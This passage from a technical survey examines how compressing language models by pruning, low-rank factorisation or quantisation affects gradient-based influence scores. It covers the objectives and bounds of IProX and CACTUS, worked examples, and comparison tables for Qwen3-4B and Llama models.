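Most compression methods do not use gradients. The simplest ones minimise the sum of the squared entries of $E=\widehat W-W$, the difference between the compressed matrix $\widehat W$ and the original $W$. More commonly, methods minimise the error in the layer's output, measured as the average of $\lVert Eh\rVert^2$ over some calibration texts. The pruning method SparseGPT does this. Neither objective controls the backpropagated gradient $\delta$, which depends on how the later layers process that output. An output error of a given size may change $\delta$ very little or greatly, depending on the error's direction.

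Chen and colleagues show this on a four-layer network trained on synthetic data. They compressed it with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the matrix of a chosen rank that is closest to the original. At low compression levels the loss stayed fairly stable, while the rank correlation between the compressed model's influence scores and the original's dropped much more quickly.

### From the effect on the loss to a weighted error

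IProX, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from the effect of the weight error on a single example's loss. To first order, the loss changes by

$$e(z)=\langle\nabla_W L(z),E\rangle=\delta^{\top}E\,h$$

Suppose that $h=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,-1)$, and that a pruning method has to remove one of the two weights in the second column of $W$, both of which equal 0.5. Either choice gives the same weight error and lowers one output by 1. Removing the weight in the first row changes the loss by $3\times(-0.5)\times2=-3$, while removing the one in the second row changes it by $+1$.

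Positive and negative effects on different examples would cancel in an average, so Chen and colleagues square them first. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the expected square is

$$\mathbb E_z[e(z)^2]=\mathbb E_z\big[\operatorname{tr}(\delta\delta^{\top}E\,hh^{\top}E^{\top})\big]$$

K-FAC treats $h$ and $\delta$ as independent, which brings in its two factors $C_h$ and $C_\delta$:

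$$\mathbb E_z[e(z)^2]\approx\operatorname{tr}(C_\delta E\,C_hE^{\top})=\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}E\,C_h^{1/2}\rVert_F^2$$

The last expression is the sum of squared entries of a reweighted error matrix. Errors count more where inputs are usually large and where the loss is usually sensitive to the layer's output. Replacing $C_\delta$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary output error, and replacing both factors with identity matrices gives the weight error.

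The effect on a text's loss is the sum of the effects at its tokens. IProX collects $h$ and $\delta$ from sampled tokens and treats each token separately, so its objective doesn't account for effects that add up or cancel within a sequence.

### The low-rank solution and the alignment stage

For low-rank compression, this objective has an exact solution. Compute $M=C_\delta^{1/2}WC_h^{1/2}$, keep its $r$ largest singular values to get $M_r$, and undo the weighting:

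$$\widehat W=C_\delta^{-1/2}M_r\,C_h^{-1/2}$$

Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, $C_h$ is the identity, and $C_\delta$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. A rank-one approximation by ordinary SVD keeps the entry 2. After weighting, the entries are 2 and 3, so IProX keeps the original entry 1.

IProX avoids forming the large matrices by estimating the two factors from 512 to 2,048 samples and working with a small matrix built from them. The drawback is that the compressed layer maps to zero any component of an input outside the span of the sampled inputs.

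This first stage treats each layer separately, and the errors compound across layers, so a second stage trains the factors $A$ and $B$ of $\widehat W=AB$ to reproduce the target's gradients. By the chain rule, a gradient $G$ with respect to $W$ corresponds to $GB^{\top}$ for $A$ and $A^{\top}G$ for $B$. The training loss substitutes the target's gradient for $G$ in these expressions and penalises the angle between the results and the proxy's own gradients for $A$ and $B$. Another term keeps the proxy's output probabilities close to the target's, which stabilises training. Together, the two stages use 1% of the candidate training data.

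The alignment loss compares the gradients of batches of four examples, so errors on individual examples can cancel. It also ignores the lengths of the gradients, which determine how much each layer contributes to the total score.

### A bound on the change in influence

Chen and colleagues support their objective with a bound, Proposition 4.1. Let $I_W(z,q)$ be one layer's contribution to the single-checkpoint TracIn score, and $\hat I_W(z,q)$ its value after compression of that layer. The proposition states that

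$$\mathbb E_{z,q}\big|\hat I_W(z,q)-I_W(z,q)\big|\ \le\ C\sqrt{\mathbb E_z[e(z)^2]}$$

for some finite constant $C$ that depends on the data. The source example and the query are independent draws, and the proof makes four assumptions:

- As the layer's output moves in a straight line from its original value to its compressed value, $\delta$ changes at a rate of at most $K(z)$.
- The average squared lengths of the inputs and of the backpropagated gradients are finite.
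- The output error $Eh$ is never close to perpendicular to $\delta$. For almost every example, the cosine between them is at least some $\eta>0$ in absolute value. Chen and colleagues call this coherence.
- The mean squared effect on the queries is at most a fixed multiple of the mean squared effect on the source examples.

The layer's input comes from earlier layers, so changing $W$ affects only $\delta$. The smoothness assumption limits the change in $\delta$ to at most $K(z)\lVert Eh\rVert$. This is enough to bound the average change in the score by a constant times the root-mean-square output error. Coherence is used only afterwards, to replace $\lVert Eh\rVert$ with $|e(z)|/(\eta\lVert\delta\rVert)$.

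The same argument therefore gives a guarantee, under fewer assumptions, for methods that minimise the plain output error. In experiments, Makni and colleagues generally measure closer agreement with the dense model when pruning uses the weighted objective, but the proposition doesn't show that this objective preserves influence better.

Coherence is also a demanding assumption. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 1/64, and the smallest of 1,000 such cosines would be around 0.00002. Because $C$ contains $1/\eta$, an $\eta$ that small would make the bound about 50,000 times larger. The value of $\eta$ also depends on the compression error. A compression method can reduce $e(z)$ by turning the output error away from $\delta$ without shrinking it, which lowers $\eta$ and raises $C$. Minimising $\mathbb E_z[e(z)^2]$ therefore does not necessarily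 minimise the bound.

### A model that fits its data exactly

A model with two parameters shows a gap in the proposition. Let $f(x)=awx$ with $a=w=1$, let the loss be half the squared error, and let the training data be $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The model fits both points, so all gradients and the TracIn score between the points are zero. If $w$ is reduced by 0.5, the predictions fall to 0.5 and 1, the gradients with respect to $w$ become $-0.5$ and $-2$, and the score for $w$ rises from 0 to 1. Since $\delta$ was zero at the original weights, $e(z)$ is zero for both points, so the proposition would imply, with any finite constant, that no score changes.

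None of the four assumptions excludes this case. The backpropagated gradient changes at a constant rate of 1, and all the required averages are finite. The assumptions about coherence and the queries hold trivially, because both sides of each inequality are zero. The error is in the proof, which divides by $\lVert\delta\rVert$. The proposition's constant, described as finite, contains the average of $K(z)^2\lVert h\rVert^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is infinite here. A correct statement would have to assume that this average is finite.

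Language models predict many tokens in ordinary text with near certainty, though they don't fit the text exactly. If the correct token has a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a length of about 0.001, and $1/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is at least 500,000. Such tokens can make the constant very large even when it is finite. The problem is likely to be worse for models trained for several epochs on a small fine-tuning set.

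Damping helps with the objective but not the bound. IProX adds 0.001 to the diagonal of $C_\delta$, which adds 0.001 times the output error to the quantity it minimises, so the objective now penalises the change in $w$.

### What the bound leaves open

Even with a finite constant, the proposition limits only the average absolute change in scores. A small average change can reorder source examples with close scores, including those at the top of the list. Conversely, doubling every score is a large change but keeps the ranking the same.

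The proposition also covers only the compressed layer's own contribution. For example, a layer $W=(1,1)$ might receive its two inputs from an earlier layer with weights 1 and 0, so that an input $x$ gives $h=(x,0)$. Pruning the second weight of $W$ leaves both the output error and $e(z)$ at zero for every $x$. But the gradient that reaches the earlier layer, $W^{\top}\delta$, changes from $(\delta,\delta)$ to $(\delta,0)$, which halves that layer's contribution to every score. Compressing several layers together also changes their inputs, which the proof assumes stay fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small mismatches may accumulate in deep networks.

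A further gap concerns the scores that IProX computes in practice. The proposition uses gradients with respect to the whole matrix $\widehat W$, while IProX saves computation by using gradients with respect to $A$ and $B$. Even if the proxy reproduced $h$ and $\delta$ perfectly, its TracIn score for a pair of single tokens would be

$$(\delta\cdot\delta')(Bh\cdot Bh')+(A^{\top}\delta\cdot A^{\top}\delta')(h\cdot h')$$

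instead of $(\delta\cdot\delta')(h\cdot h')$. With the source vectors used above and a query with $h'=(2,1)$ and $\delta'=(1,1)$, the target's score is 8. If $A$ and $B$ keep only the second output and the second input, the proxy's score is $4-4=0$.

For curvature-weighted scores, Chen and colleagues prove a separate bound with a different objective:

$$\lVert C_\delta^{-1/2}E\,C_h^{-1/2}\rVert_F^2$$

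The error weighting is now inverted, as it is in the score itself, so errors in directions with large inputs and gradients count least. A proxy that is optimal for TracIn scores is therefore generally not optimal for curvature-weighted ones. The bound also doesn't show that minimising its weighted error is the best choice. The proof first bounds the change in influence by the unweighted error in the model's weights, which ordinary SVD minimises, and then converts that into the weighted error, which makes the constant larger. It also keeps $C_h$ and $C_\delta$ fixed at the target's values, so it doesn't cover curvature estimated on the compressed model.

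### The same objective from preserving the loss

The weighted error is older than its use for influence. Van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, derived it in order to prune language models with as little increase in loss as possible. For a weight change $\Delta$, the average loss is approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+\nabla L^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

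If training has reached a minimum, the average gradient is zero and only the last term remains. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over per-example gradients $g$. The last term then becomes half the average of $(g\cdot\Delta)^2$. Since $g\cdot\Delta$ is the first-order effect on one example's loss, this is half the quantity that IProX minimises. Treating layers separately and applying K-FAC gives the same weighted error, multiplied by one half.

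Strictly, the Fisher matrix uses gradients for labels drawn from the model's own predictions. In practice the method uses the actual text, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. In the exact-fit example, the predicted rise in loss is zero with the actual labels. Instead drawing labels from a normal distribution with variance 1 around each prediction gives an average squared gradient of 2.5 for $w$ and a predicted rise of $\tfrac12\times2.5\times0.5^2=0.3125$, which is exactly how much the average loss rises. The objective would then include the change that IProX's version leaves out, but a bound on influence would still need its own proof.

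LLM-Surgeon uses the objective both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust those that remain. It estimates the cost of removing the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ as

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{2\,[C_\delta^{-1}]_{ii}\,[C_h^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

The inverse matrices account for how well other weights can compensate for a removed one. Suppose a single output is the sum of two inputs, each with an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.9, and that $C_\delta=1$. Removing the second weight without adjusting the first raises the objective by 0.5. Changing the first weight from 1 to 1.9 reduces that increase to 0.095.

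LLM-Surgeon compares these costs across the whole network, so it removes more weights from layers that tolerate pruning well. It computes one joint adjustment for many removed weights instead of adding up separate adjustments. It works in several rounds and re-estimates the curvature after each. Between rounds it can also make a low-rank correction for a nonzero average gradient.

### How CACTUS solves the objective

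Repeated rounds are slow. Makni and colleagues report that LLM-Surgeon took more than 20 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips to remove half the weights of Qwen3-4B in five rounds. Their method, CACTUS, minimises the same weighted error more than 28 times faster on a less powerful chip. It can also produce weights that are the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix.

CACTUS first runs the dense model on 128 calibration sequences and records $C_\delta$ for every layer. It then compresses the layers in order, computing each $C_h$ from the outputs of the layers already compressed. The objective therefore accounts for how compression changes each layer's inputs, but not for how it changes the backpropagated gradients.

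For each layer, CACTUS looks for a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix $L$ whose sum is close to $W$ under the weighted error. Finding the best sparse matrix directly would mean searching over a huge number of patterns of zeros, so CACTUS uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. It keeps two versions of the sparse part, a matrix $S$ that may have any entries and a matrix $D$ that must satisfy the sparsity constraint. A penalty $\rho$ pushes $S$ and $D$ closer together, and a matrix $V$ accumulates the differences between them. Each iteration has four steps.

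1. CACTUS updates $S$ by minimising the weighted error plus the penalty, which amounts to solving

$$C_\delta S\,C_h+\tfrac{\rho}{2}S=C_\delta(W-L)C_h+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(D-V)$$

2. It updates $L$ by applying IProX's weighted SVD to $W-S$. It rejects the new $L$ if it has moved too far relative to the change in $S$.
3. It updates $D$ by keeping the largest entries of $S+V$ that the sparsity pattern allows and setting the rest to zero.
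4. It updates $V$ and usually increases $\rho$.

The final result is $D+L$. For pure pruning, $L$ stays at zero throughout.

The first step makes the method fast. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million unknown entries, and solving for them as one general linear system would take on the order of $10^{21}$ operations. In coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $C_\delta$ and $C_h$, solving for each entry takes a single division. CACTUS computes the eigenvectors once per layer, and each solution then takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations.

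CACTUS damps $C_\delta$ by adding 10% of its average diagonal entry. Unlike IProX's fixed amount, this amount would be zero in the exact-fit example, so the objective would still not penalize the change in $w$.

Makni and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if $\rho$ never decreases and grows fast enough. Under these conditions, $S$ and $D$ approach the same sparse matrix, and $L$ approaches a matrix within the rank limit. The theorem doesn't show that the result minimises the weighted error, since a rising penalty eventually forces the matrices to settle whether or not they have reached a good solution. It also doesn't cover influence.

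The theorem holds for any finite limit on how far $L$ may move relative to $S$. In one of the paper's experiments, half-compressed Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 18.3 on web text with the default limit of 10. With a limit of 0.3, CACTUS rejected every low-rank update and the perplexity was 36.7.

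## Direct comparisons of scores on full and compressed language models

The bounds and convergence proofs don't establish how much compression changes a real language model's influence scores. Makni and colleagues measured this directly in the October 2026 paper that introduced CACTUS. They compared scores from dense and compressed versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. Agreement ranged from almost perfect to almost none, depending on the type of score, the model and the compression method.

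### The test and its limits

The source examples were 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and the queries were 100 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage was 512 tokens long. For every passage, Makni and colleagues computed the gradient of the linear layers at one checkpoint and projected it to 8,192 numbers. The inner products of all source gradients with all query gradients give 100,000 scores per model. They computed both plain TracIn scores and K-FAC-weighted scores at compression levels of 30%, 50% and 70%.

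Every compression method used 128 other C4 sequences for calibration. The methods were therefore most likely to preserve the model's behaviour on text like the source examples, and agreement could be lower on code, dialogue or other languages. The published standard errors cover only the variation between passages. Makni and colleagues report no repeats with other calibration texts or another random projection, so the noise ceiling is unknown. They also didn't retrain any model on different subsets of the data, so the results can't show whether either set of scores predicts the effect of removing data.

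The table gives the results for CACTUS. The two smaller models are pruned. Llama-3-8B has the 2:4 pattern plus a low-rank correction of rank 256, and the paper reports only TracIn results for it.

| Model and compression | Score | Source cosine | Query cosine | Rank correlation | Top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 30% | TracIn | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.984 | 83.7% |
| | Curvature-weighted | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.624 | 38.8% |
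| Qwen3-4B, 50% | TracIn | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.927 | 69.7% |
| | Curvature-weighted | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.211 | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 70% | TracIn | 0.475 | 0.468 | 0.666 | 30.3% |
| | Curvature-weighted | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.044 | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 30% | TracIn | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.685 | 42.8% |
| | Curvature-weighted | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 50% | TracIn | 0.524 | 0.512 | 0.252 | 15.0% |
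| | Curvature-weighted | 0.444 | 0.434 | 0.171 | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 70% | TracIn | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.043 | 6.8% |
| | Curvature-weighted | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, 2:4 + rank 256 | TracIn | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.236 | 22.4% |

### TracIn and curvature-weighted scores

Pruning Qwen3-4B changes its curvature-weighted influence rankings much more than its TracIn rankings. With half the weights removed, the TracIn rankings have an average rank correlation of 0.927 with the dense model's, and the pruned model recovers about 35 of the dense model's top 50 source examples. With curvature weighting, the correlation is 0.211 and the pruned model recovers between seven and eight of the top 50, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. At 70% compression, the correlation is 0.666 for TracIn and 0.044 with curvature weighting.

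The choice of score matters much less for Llama-3.2-1B. Its TracIn correlations are 0.685, 0.252 and 0.043 at the three levels, and its curvature-weighted correlations are 0.570, 0.171 and 0.009. The curvature-weighted correlations are close to Qwen3-4B's, so the large difference between the two models comes almost entirely from their TracIn rankings.

Llama-3.2-1B at 30% compression has higher gradient cosines than Qwen3-4B at 50%, yet its TracIn rank correlation is lower (0.685 versus 0.927), so the size of the gradient errors alone doesn't explain the difference. Something about Qwen3-4B's gradients makes its rankings less sensitive to errors.

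### Do shared directions explain the difference?

A simple model gives a baseline for how much agreement to expect from gradients with a given cosine. Suppose that the gradients of different texts point in unrelated random directions and that compression adds a random error to each. If all gradients have length 1 and $c$ is the cosine between a gradient and its compressed version, then

$$\hat g = c\,g+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$$

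where $u$ is another random direction. Let $c_s$ be the cosine for source examples and $c_q$ the cosine for queries. The score from the compressed model is then

$$\hat g_z\cdot\hat g_q = c_s c_q\,(g_z\cdot g_q)+\text{unrelated terms}$$

Since both sets of scores have the same variance, their expected correlation is $c_sc_q$. The next table compares this product with the rank correlations for CACTUS pruning.

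| Model and score | 30%: product, measured | 50%: product, measured | 70%: product, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TracIn | 0.85, 0.98 | 0.58, 0.93 | 0.22, 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, curvature-weighted | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TracIn | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curvature-weighted | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.19, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The product is close to the measured value everywhere except for Qwen3-4B's TracIn scores, where the measured agreement is far higher than the product. It also fits the other pruned and sparse-plus-low-rank versions of Llama-3.2-1B. At 30% compression, the product is within 0.03 of the measured TracIn correlation for all seven.

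A plausible explanation is that Qwen3-4B's gradients share one or a few strong directions that remain after pruning. As in the earlier example with three source examples and two queries, these directions would give every query much the same ranking, and K-FAC weighting would remove much of that similarity. Makni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The results for badly damaged models are consistent with this explanation. A low-rank version of Qwen3-4B at 70% compression has a perplexity of 490 on WikiText-2, compared with 13.7 for the dense model. Its TracIn rankings have an average correlation of 0.18 with the dense model's, while the curvature-weighted correlation is zero. A model that predicts text this badly probably retains little detail about which passages matter for which query, but it could retain a common direction.

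*LESSER* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, provides evidence from uncompressed models. The gradients of two random batches of 128 training examples had a median cosine of 0.81 across 20 combinations of model and task, which the paper attributes largely to a direction that typical batches share. But averaging over a batch exaggerates that direction because the differences between examples cancel. If the examples are independent draws, the shared part contributes $\mu^2$ to the squared length of a batch gradient and the individual differences contribute $\sigma^2/128$. A cosine of 0.81 between batches then implies an average cosine of only about 0.03 between individual examples. This could still affect a ranking, since two unrelated directions in 8,192 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.011, but it is much weaker evidence than a cosine of 0.81 between individual examples would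 be.

The gap between the two types of score could instead come from K-FAC weighting, which enlarges gradient components in directions where the dense model's gradients are usually small. If compression adds errors in those directions, the weighting enlarges the errors too. Using the dense model's curvature for both models could make this worse, because these directions get a large weight even if the compressed model's gradients are often large there. Weighting each model's gradients with its own curvature would show how much the shared curvature contributes.

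Several checks could separate the explanations:

- Compare rankings for mismatched queries, as suggested earlier. If Qwen3-4B's correlation stays close to 0.98 at 30% compression, most of the agreement has nothing to do with the particular query.
- Subtract the average query gradient from every query gradient, which is equivalent to the earlier check of subtracting each source example's average score. Subtracting the average source gradient would not help, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount.
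- Remove the few directions in which the gradients vary most, then recompute the TracIn rankings. If shared directions explain the high agreement, Qwen3-4B's correlations should fall towards the product of its cosines.
- Increase the damping in the K-FAC weighting. If agreement rises even after removing the shared directions, enlarged errors are probably part of the cause.

The first three checks need only the projected gradients that the original comparison already produced. A precaution from *LESSER* is useful for the second. When *LESSER* subtracts an average gradient from two batches, it estimates the average from different random samples for each batch, so that chance errors in the estimate don't count as similarity.

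### A possible artefact of the projection

The shared projection errors described earlier could also explain why the product fits the measured correlations so closely. When source and query gradients are nearly perpendicular, the errors in the two models also have a correlation of about $c_sc_q$. If the true cosine between a source gradient and a query gradient is usually well below 0.011, the projected scores consist mostly of these errors.

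In that case, a curvature-weighted correlation of 0.62 would show that compression preserved the individual gradients fairly well, but it would be weak evidence about the true influence rankings. The unprojected scores could agree more or less closely than that. This is more of a concern if curvature weighting removes a component that many gradients share, because the gradients are then closer to perpendicular. Larger projections would reduce the problem, and the separate projections suggested earlier would show how serious it is.

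### Differences between models

The results don't show whether a model's family affects fidelity, because Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B differ about fourfold in size as well as in developer. Llama-3-8B is larger than both, but it is compressed in a different format. The 2:4 pattern restricts which weights can stay, while the correction adds parameters back. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a rank-256 correction has one eighth as many parameters as the original matrix, so the compressed layer has about 62.5% as many parameters as the original.

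Llama-3-8B nevertheless has a TracIn rank correlation of only 0.236, compared with 0.927 for Qwen3-4B with half its weights removed. So size alone probably doesn't explain Qwen3-4B's high agreement, unless the 2:4 pattern is particularly damaging. Makni and colleagues also compressed Llama-3-8B with two other methods in the same format, and the correlations with the dense model were lower, at 0.093 and 0.170.

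Correlations can also vary widely between queries. The standard error for Llama-3-8B is 0.026 with 100 queries, which implies a standard deviation of 0.26 between queries, slightly more than the average correlation. For Qwen3-4B at 30% pruning, the standard deviation is only about 0.01. The average correlation is therefore a poor guide to the result for a particular query on Llama-3-8B, though it describes the pruned Qwen3-4B well.

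### Pruning, low-rank factorisation and combinations

Makni and colleagues compared CACTUS with methods that have different objectives and formats. SparseGPT, ALPS, OATS, 3BASiL and SVD-LLM(W) use only input statistics. SparseGPT and ALPS prune weights while trying to preserve each layer's output, OATS and 3BASiL combine a pruned matrix with a low-rank one, and SVD-LLM(W) is purely low-rank. LLM-Surgeon, CACTUS and IProX use the weighted objective, and IPSVD is IProX without its alignment stage.

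The table shows C4 perplexity and average rank correlation at 50% compression. The paper does not report IProX on Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Qwen3-4B perplexity | TracIn | Curvature-weighted | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity | TracIn | Curvature-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 19.85 | 1 | 1 | 14.01 | 1 | 1 |
| SparseGPT | 24.43 | 0.874 | 0.138 | 26.54 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| ALPS | 22.60 | 0.895 | 0.190 | 22.20 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
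| LLM-Surgeon | 23.50 | 0.864 | 0.140 | 21.39 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| CACTUS, pruning | 21.85 | 0.927 | 0.211 | 19.43 | 0.252 | 0.171 |
| OATS | 23.97 | 0.804 | 0.140 | 29.29 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 3BASiL | 21.63 | 0.919 | 0.252 | 19.98 | 0.227 | 0.140 |
| CACTUS, sparse plus low-rank | 21.38 | 0.937 | 0.259 | 18.27 | 0.327 | 0.219 |
| SVD-LLM(W) | 176.58 | 0.193 | 0.013 | 403.18 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| IPSVD | 94.19 | 0.354 | 0.021 | 198.39 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
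| IProX | – | – | – | 68.82 | 0.075 | 0.009 |

ALPS and CACTUS are the most informative pair for judging the weighted objective, because both prune with ADMM. CACTUS has the higher rank correlation on both models and for both types of score. On Qwen3-4B, its overlap for the TracIn top 5% is also higher, at 69.7% compared with 58.5% for ALPS, but the curvature-weighted overlap is about 15% for both. The weighted objective is not sufficient by itself, because LLM-Surgeon also minimises it and agrees less well with the dense Qwen3-4B than ALPS does. On Llama-3.2-1B, LLM-Surgeon does better than ALPS.

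Combining a pruned matrix with a low-rank one gives the best agreement with the original model's scores at the same parameter budget. At 50% compression, the low-rank part gets about 30% of the remaining parameters. For CACTUS, this raises the TracIn correlation on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.252 to 0.327, but the method is slower. Compressing Qwen3-4B this way took almost three hours, compared with 42 minutes for pruning.

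Influence scores from purely low-rank proxies of Llama-3.2-1B barely correlate with the dense model's scores, even at 30% compression. The TracIn correlations at that level are 0.013 for SVD-LLM(W), 0.028 for IPSVD and 0.067 for IProX. The compression level understates how much these methods remove, because a factorised square matrix at 30% compression keeps only 35% of its full rank, whereas a pruned one can still have full rank.

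The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to IProX because it measures gradients with respect to the full weight matrices, while IProX's training aligns gradients with respect to the two factors. Chen and colleagues also built their proxies from models that had already been fine-tuned briefly, and used samples from the data they wanted to score. But the near-zero correlations mean that a low-rank proxy's usefulness for choosing fine-tuning data isn't evidence that it reproduces the target's scores.

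At 70% compression on Llama-3.2-1B, IProX has a TracIn correlation of 0.051 but the highest top-5% overlap of all ten methods, at 10.4%. An overlap this small can mislead, because gradient lengths could produce it even if the gradient directions were unrelated. A source example with a long gradient tends to have an extreme score, positive or negative, for every query. If the same examples have long gradients in both models, they will appear in both top lists more often than expected by chance. A fairer baseline would keep each example's gradient length and randomise its direction.

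### Perplexity as a guide to fidelity

Compression can change which source examples get the highest influence scores even when perplexity, the measure developers usually use to judge a compressed model, stays close to the original. Removing 30% of Llama-3.2-1B's weights with CACTUS raises C4 perplexity by about 7%, from 14.01 to 15.03, but only 43% of the source examples in TracIn's top 5% for the original model are also in the top 5% for the pruned model. For Qwen3-4B, the same compression raises perplexity by only 2%, and the curvature-weighted overlap is 39%.

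A small change in loss can accompany a large change in the gradient because well-predicted tokens have small gradients. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss rises by only 0.01, but the gradient with respect to that token's output score doubles. Such changes shift how much weight each token has in a passage's gradient, which changes the gradient's direction even when the model's average performance is almost the same.

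Perplexity also can't be used to compare overlap between models. Qwen3-4B at 50% pruning has a larger relative rise in C4 perplexity than Llama-3.2-1B at 30% (10% compared with 7%), but its TracIn overlap is higher (70% compared with 43%).

Perplexity is much more useful for comparing compression methods on the same model. On Llama-3.2-1B, ranking the ten methods by C4 perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by the cosine similarity of the source gradients under TracIn, at both 30% and 50% compression. On Qwen3-4B at 50%, the two rankings nearly match. Much of this agreement comes from the large differences between good and bad methods, and the agreement is less reliable when methods perform similarly or compression is severe.

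Makni and colleagues point out one exception. At 50% compression of Qwen3-4B, 3BASiL has a better WikiText-2 perplexity than CACTUS pruning (15.34 compared with 16.27), but its source gradients are less similar to the dense model's (0.743 compared with 0.762). This counterexample is weak because the two methods have almost the same TracIn overlap (69.5% and 69.7%), and 3BASiL does better on all four measures with curvature weighting.

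The same model at 70% compression is a clearer case. ALPS produces a much better language model than LLM-Surgeon, with a C4 perplexity of 34.95 compared with 49.54. Their TracIn rank correlations are almost equal, at 0.534 and 0.524. But ALPS retains only 7.0% of the top 5% of source examples, barely above chance, while LLM-Surgeon retains 22.5%. Choosing a proxy by perplexity, or even by rank correlation, would therefore favor ALPS, even though it loses almost all of the top examples.

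Loss and influence diverge similarly in Chen and colleagues' four-layer network for a synthetic classification task. Influence degraded faster than loss under ordinary SVD, while their weighted version preserved much more influence at about the same loss. Two compressed models with similar losses can therefore have considerably different influence scores. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well low-rank proxies preserve influence in language models, since scores from the same weighted method had almost no agreement with those from the dense Llama-3.2-1B.

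### Agreement with LoGRA's projection

Makni and colleagues also tested whether compressed models work with LoGRA's layer-by-layer projection. They applied 2:4 pruning to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B, left the attention layers dense, and compared the projected gradients of the feed-forward layers. They used the same random projections of rank 64 for every model.

For the sparse-plus-low-rank model, they had to keep the low-rank correction from changing what LoGRA measures, so they put the correction and LoGRA's random projections into one wider add-on layer. Within this layer, only the correction contributed to the model's output. After backpropagation, they kept only the block of the gradient for the random projections, which is exactly the gradient LoGRA would produce for the compressed model.

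| Method | Source cosine | Query cosine | Rank correlation | Top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 0.593 | 0.489 | 0.628 | 39.8% |
| LLM-Surgeon, one round | 0.630 | 0.557 | 0.708 | 44.5% |
| LLM-Surgeon, five rounds | 0.635 | 0.570 | 0.706 | 49.9% |
| CACTUS, pruning | 0.645 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 58.3% |
| CACTUS, 2:4 + rank 64 | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.804 | 59.7% |

CACTUS again performs best. A small low-rank correction raises the rank correlation from 0.730 to 0.804 but the overlap by less than two percentage points. Four more rounds of LLM-Surgeon raise the overlap by about five points without improving the rank correlation. Which method appears to preserve more influence can therefore depend on whether the comparison covers the whole ranked list or only its top.

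The rank correlations are also well above the products of the cosines, as they are for Qwen3-4B's TracIn scores. For CACTUS pruning, the product is 0.38 and the measured correlation is 0.73. This makes it less likely that the earlier excess was due to chance in one random projection. The results don't isolate the effect of LoGRA, because this test also used a stricter sparsity pattern and fewer layers than the main comparison.

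### Quantised and distilled models

There appears to be no published comparison of influence scores, rankings or per-example gradients between a dense language model and a quantised version of it. The closest evidence comes from Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *QLESS*, is mainly about storing gradients in fewer bits, but in one experiment they also quantised the model that produces the gradients. They scored about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples with Qwen2.5-7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, selected the top 5% at each precision, and measured accuracy after fine-tuning.

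With gradients stored at 16 bits, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 71.70% using the 16-bit model's scores, and 71.62% and 71.82% using the compressed models' scores. A random 5% of the data gave 70.86%, so the 16-bit model's scores improved accuracy by only 0.84 percentage points, and a worse selection would be hard to detect. The experiment suggests that 4-bit quantisation does not badly harm data selection in this setting, but it doesn't measure how closely the scores match. Quantising to 4 bits also saved only a modest amount of memory, reducing use from 35.4 to 26.1 gigabytes.

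Makni and colleagues leave quantisation to future work and warn that some methods change the geometry of the gradients. Such methods may rotate a weight matrix before rounding it. The rotation changes a gradient's coordinates, so the gradient would look different from the dense model's even without any rounding error. But rotating two gradients in the same way does not change their inner product, so one can compare TracIn rankings without undoing the rotation. A test on the same 1,100 passages would require no retraining.

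The nearest available measurement for distilled models comes from IProX, whose second stage includes distillation. On Llama-3.2-1B at 50% compression, this stage reduced C4 perplexity from 198 to 69 but raised the TracIn rank correlation only from 0.019 to 0.075. Better imitation of the outputs thus improved the influence rankings only slightly, although the low-rank restriction may have limited both. An ordinary distilled model has no such restriction and usually gets far more training, but neither Makni and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report score agreement for such a model.

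## Which training examples and queries compression is likely to affect

A compressed model's influence scores can match the original's well on average and still match poorly on a few queries. The evidence about which queries those might be is indirect, because most of it concerns changes in what models predict or recite rather than in influence scores. The earliest work used image classifiers.

### Images that pruned networks classify differently

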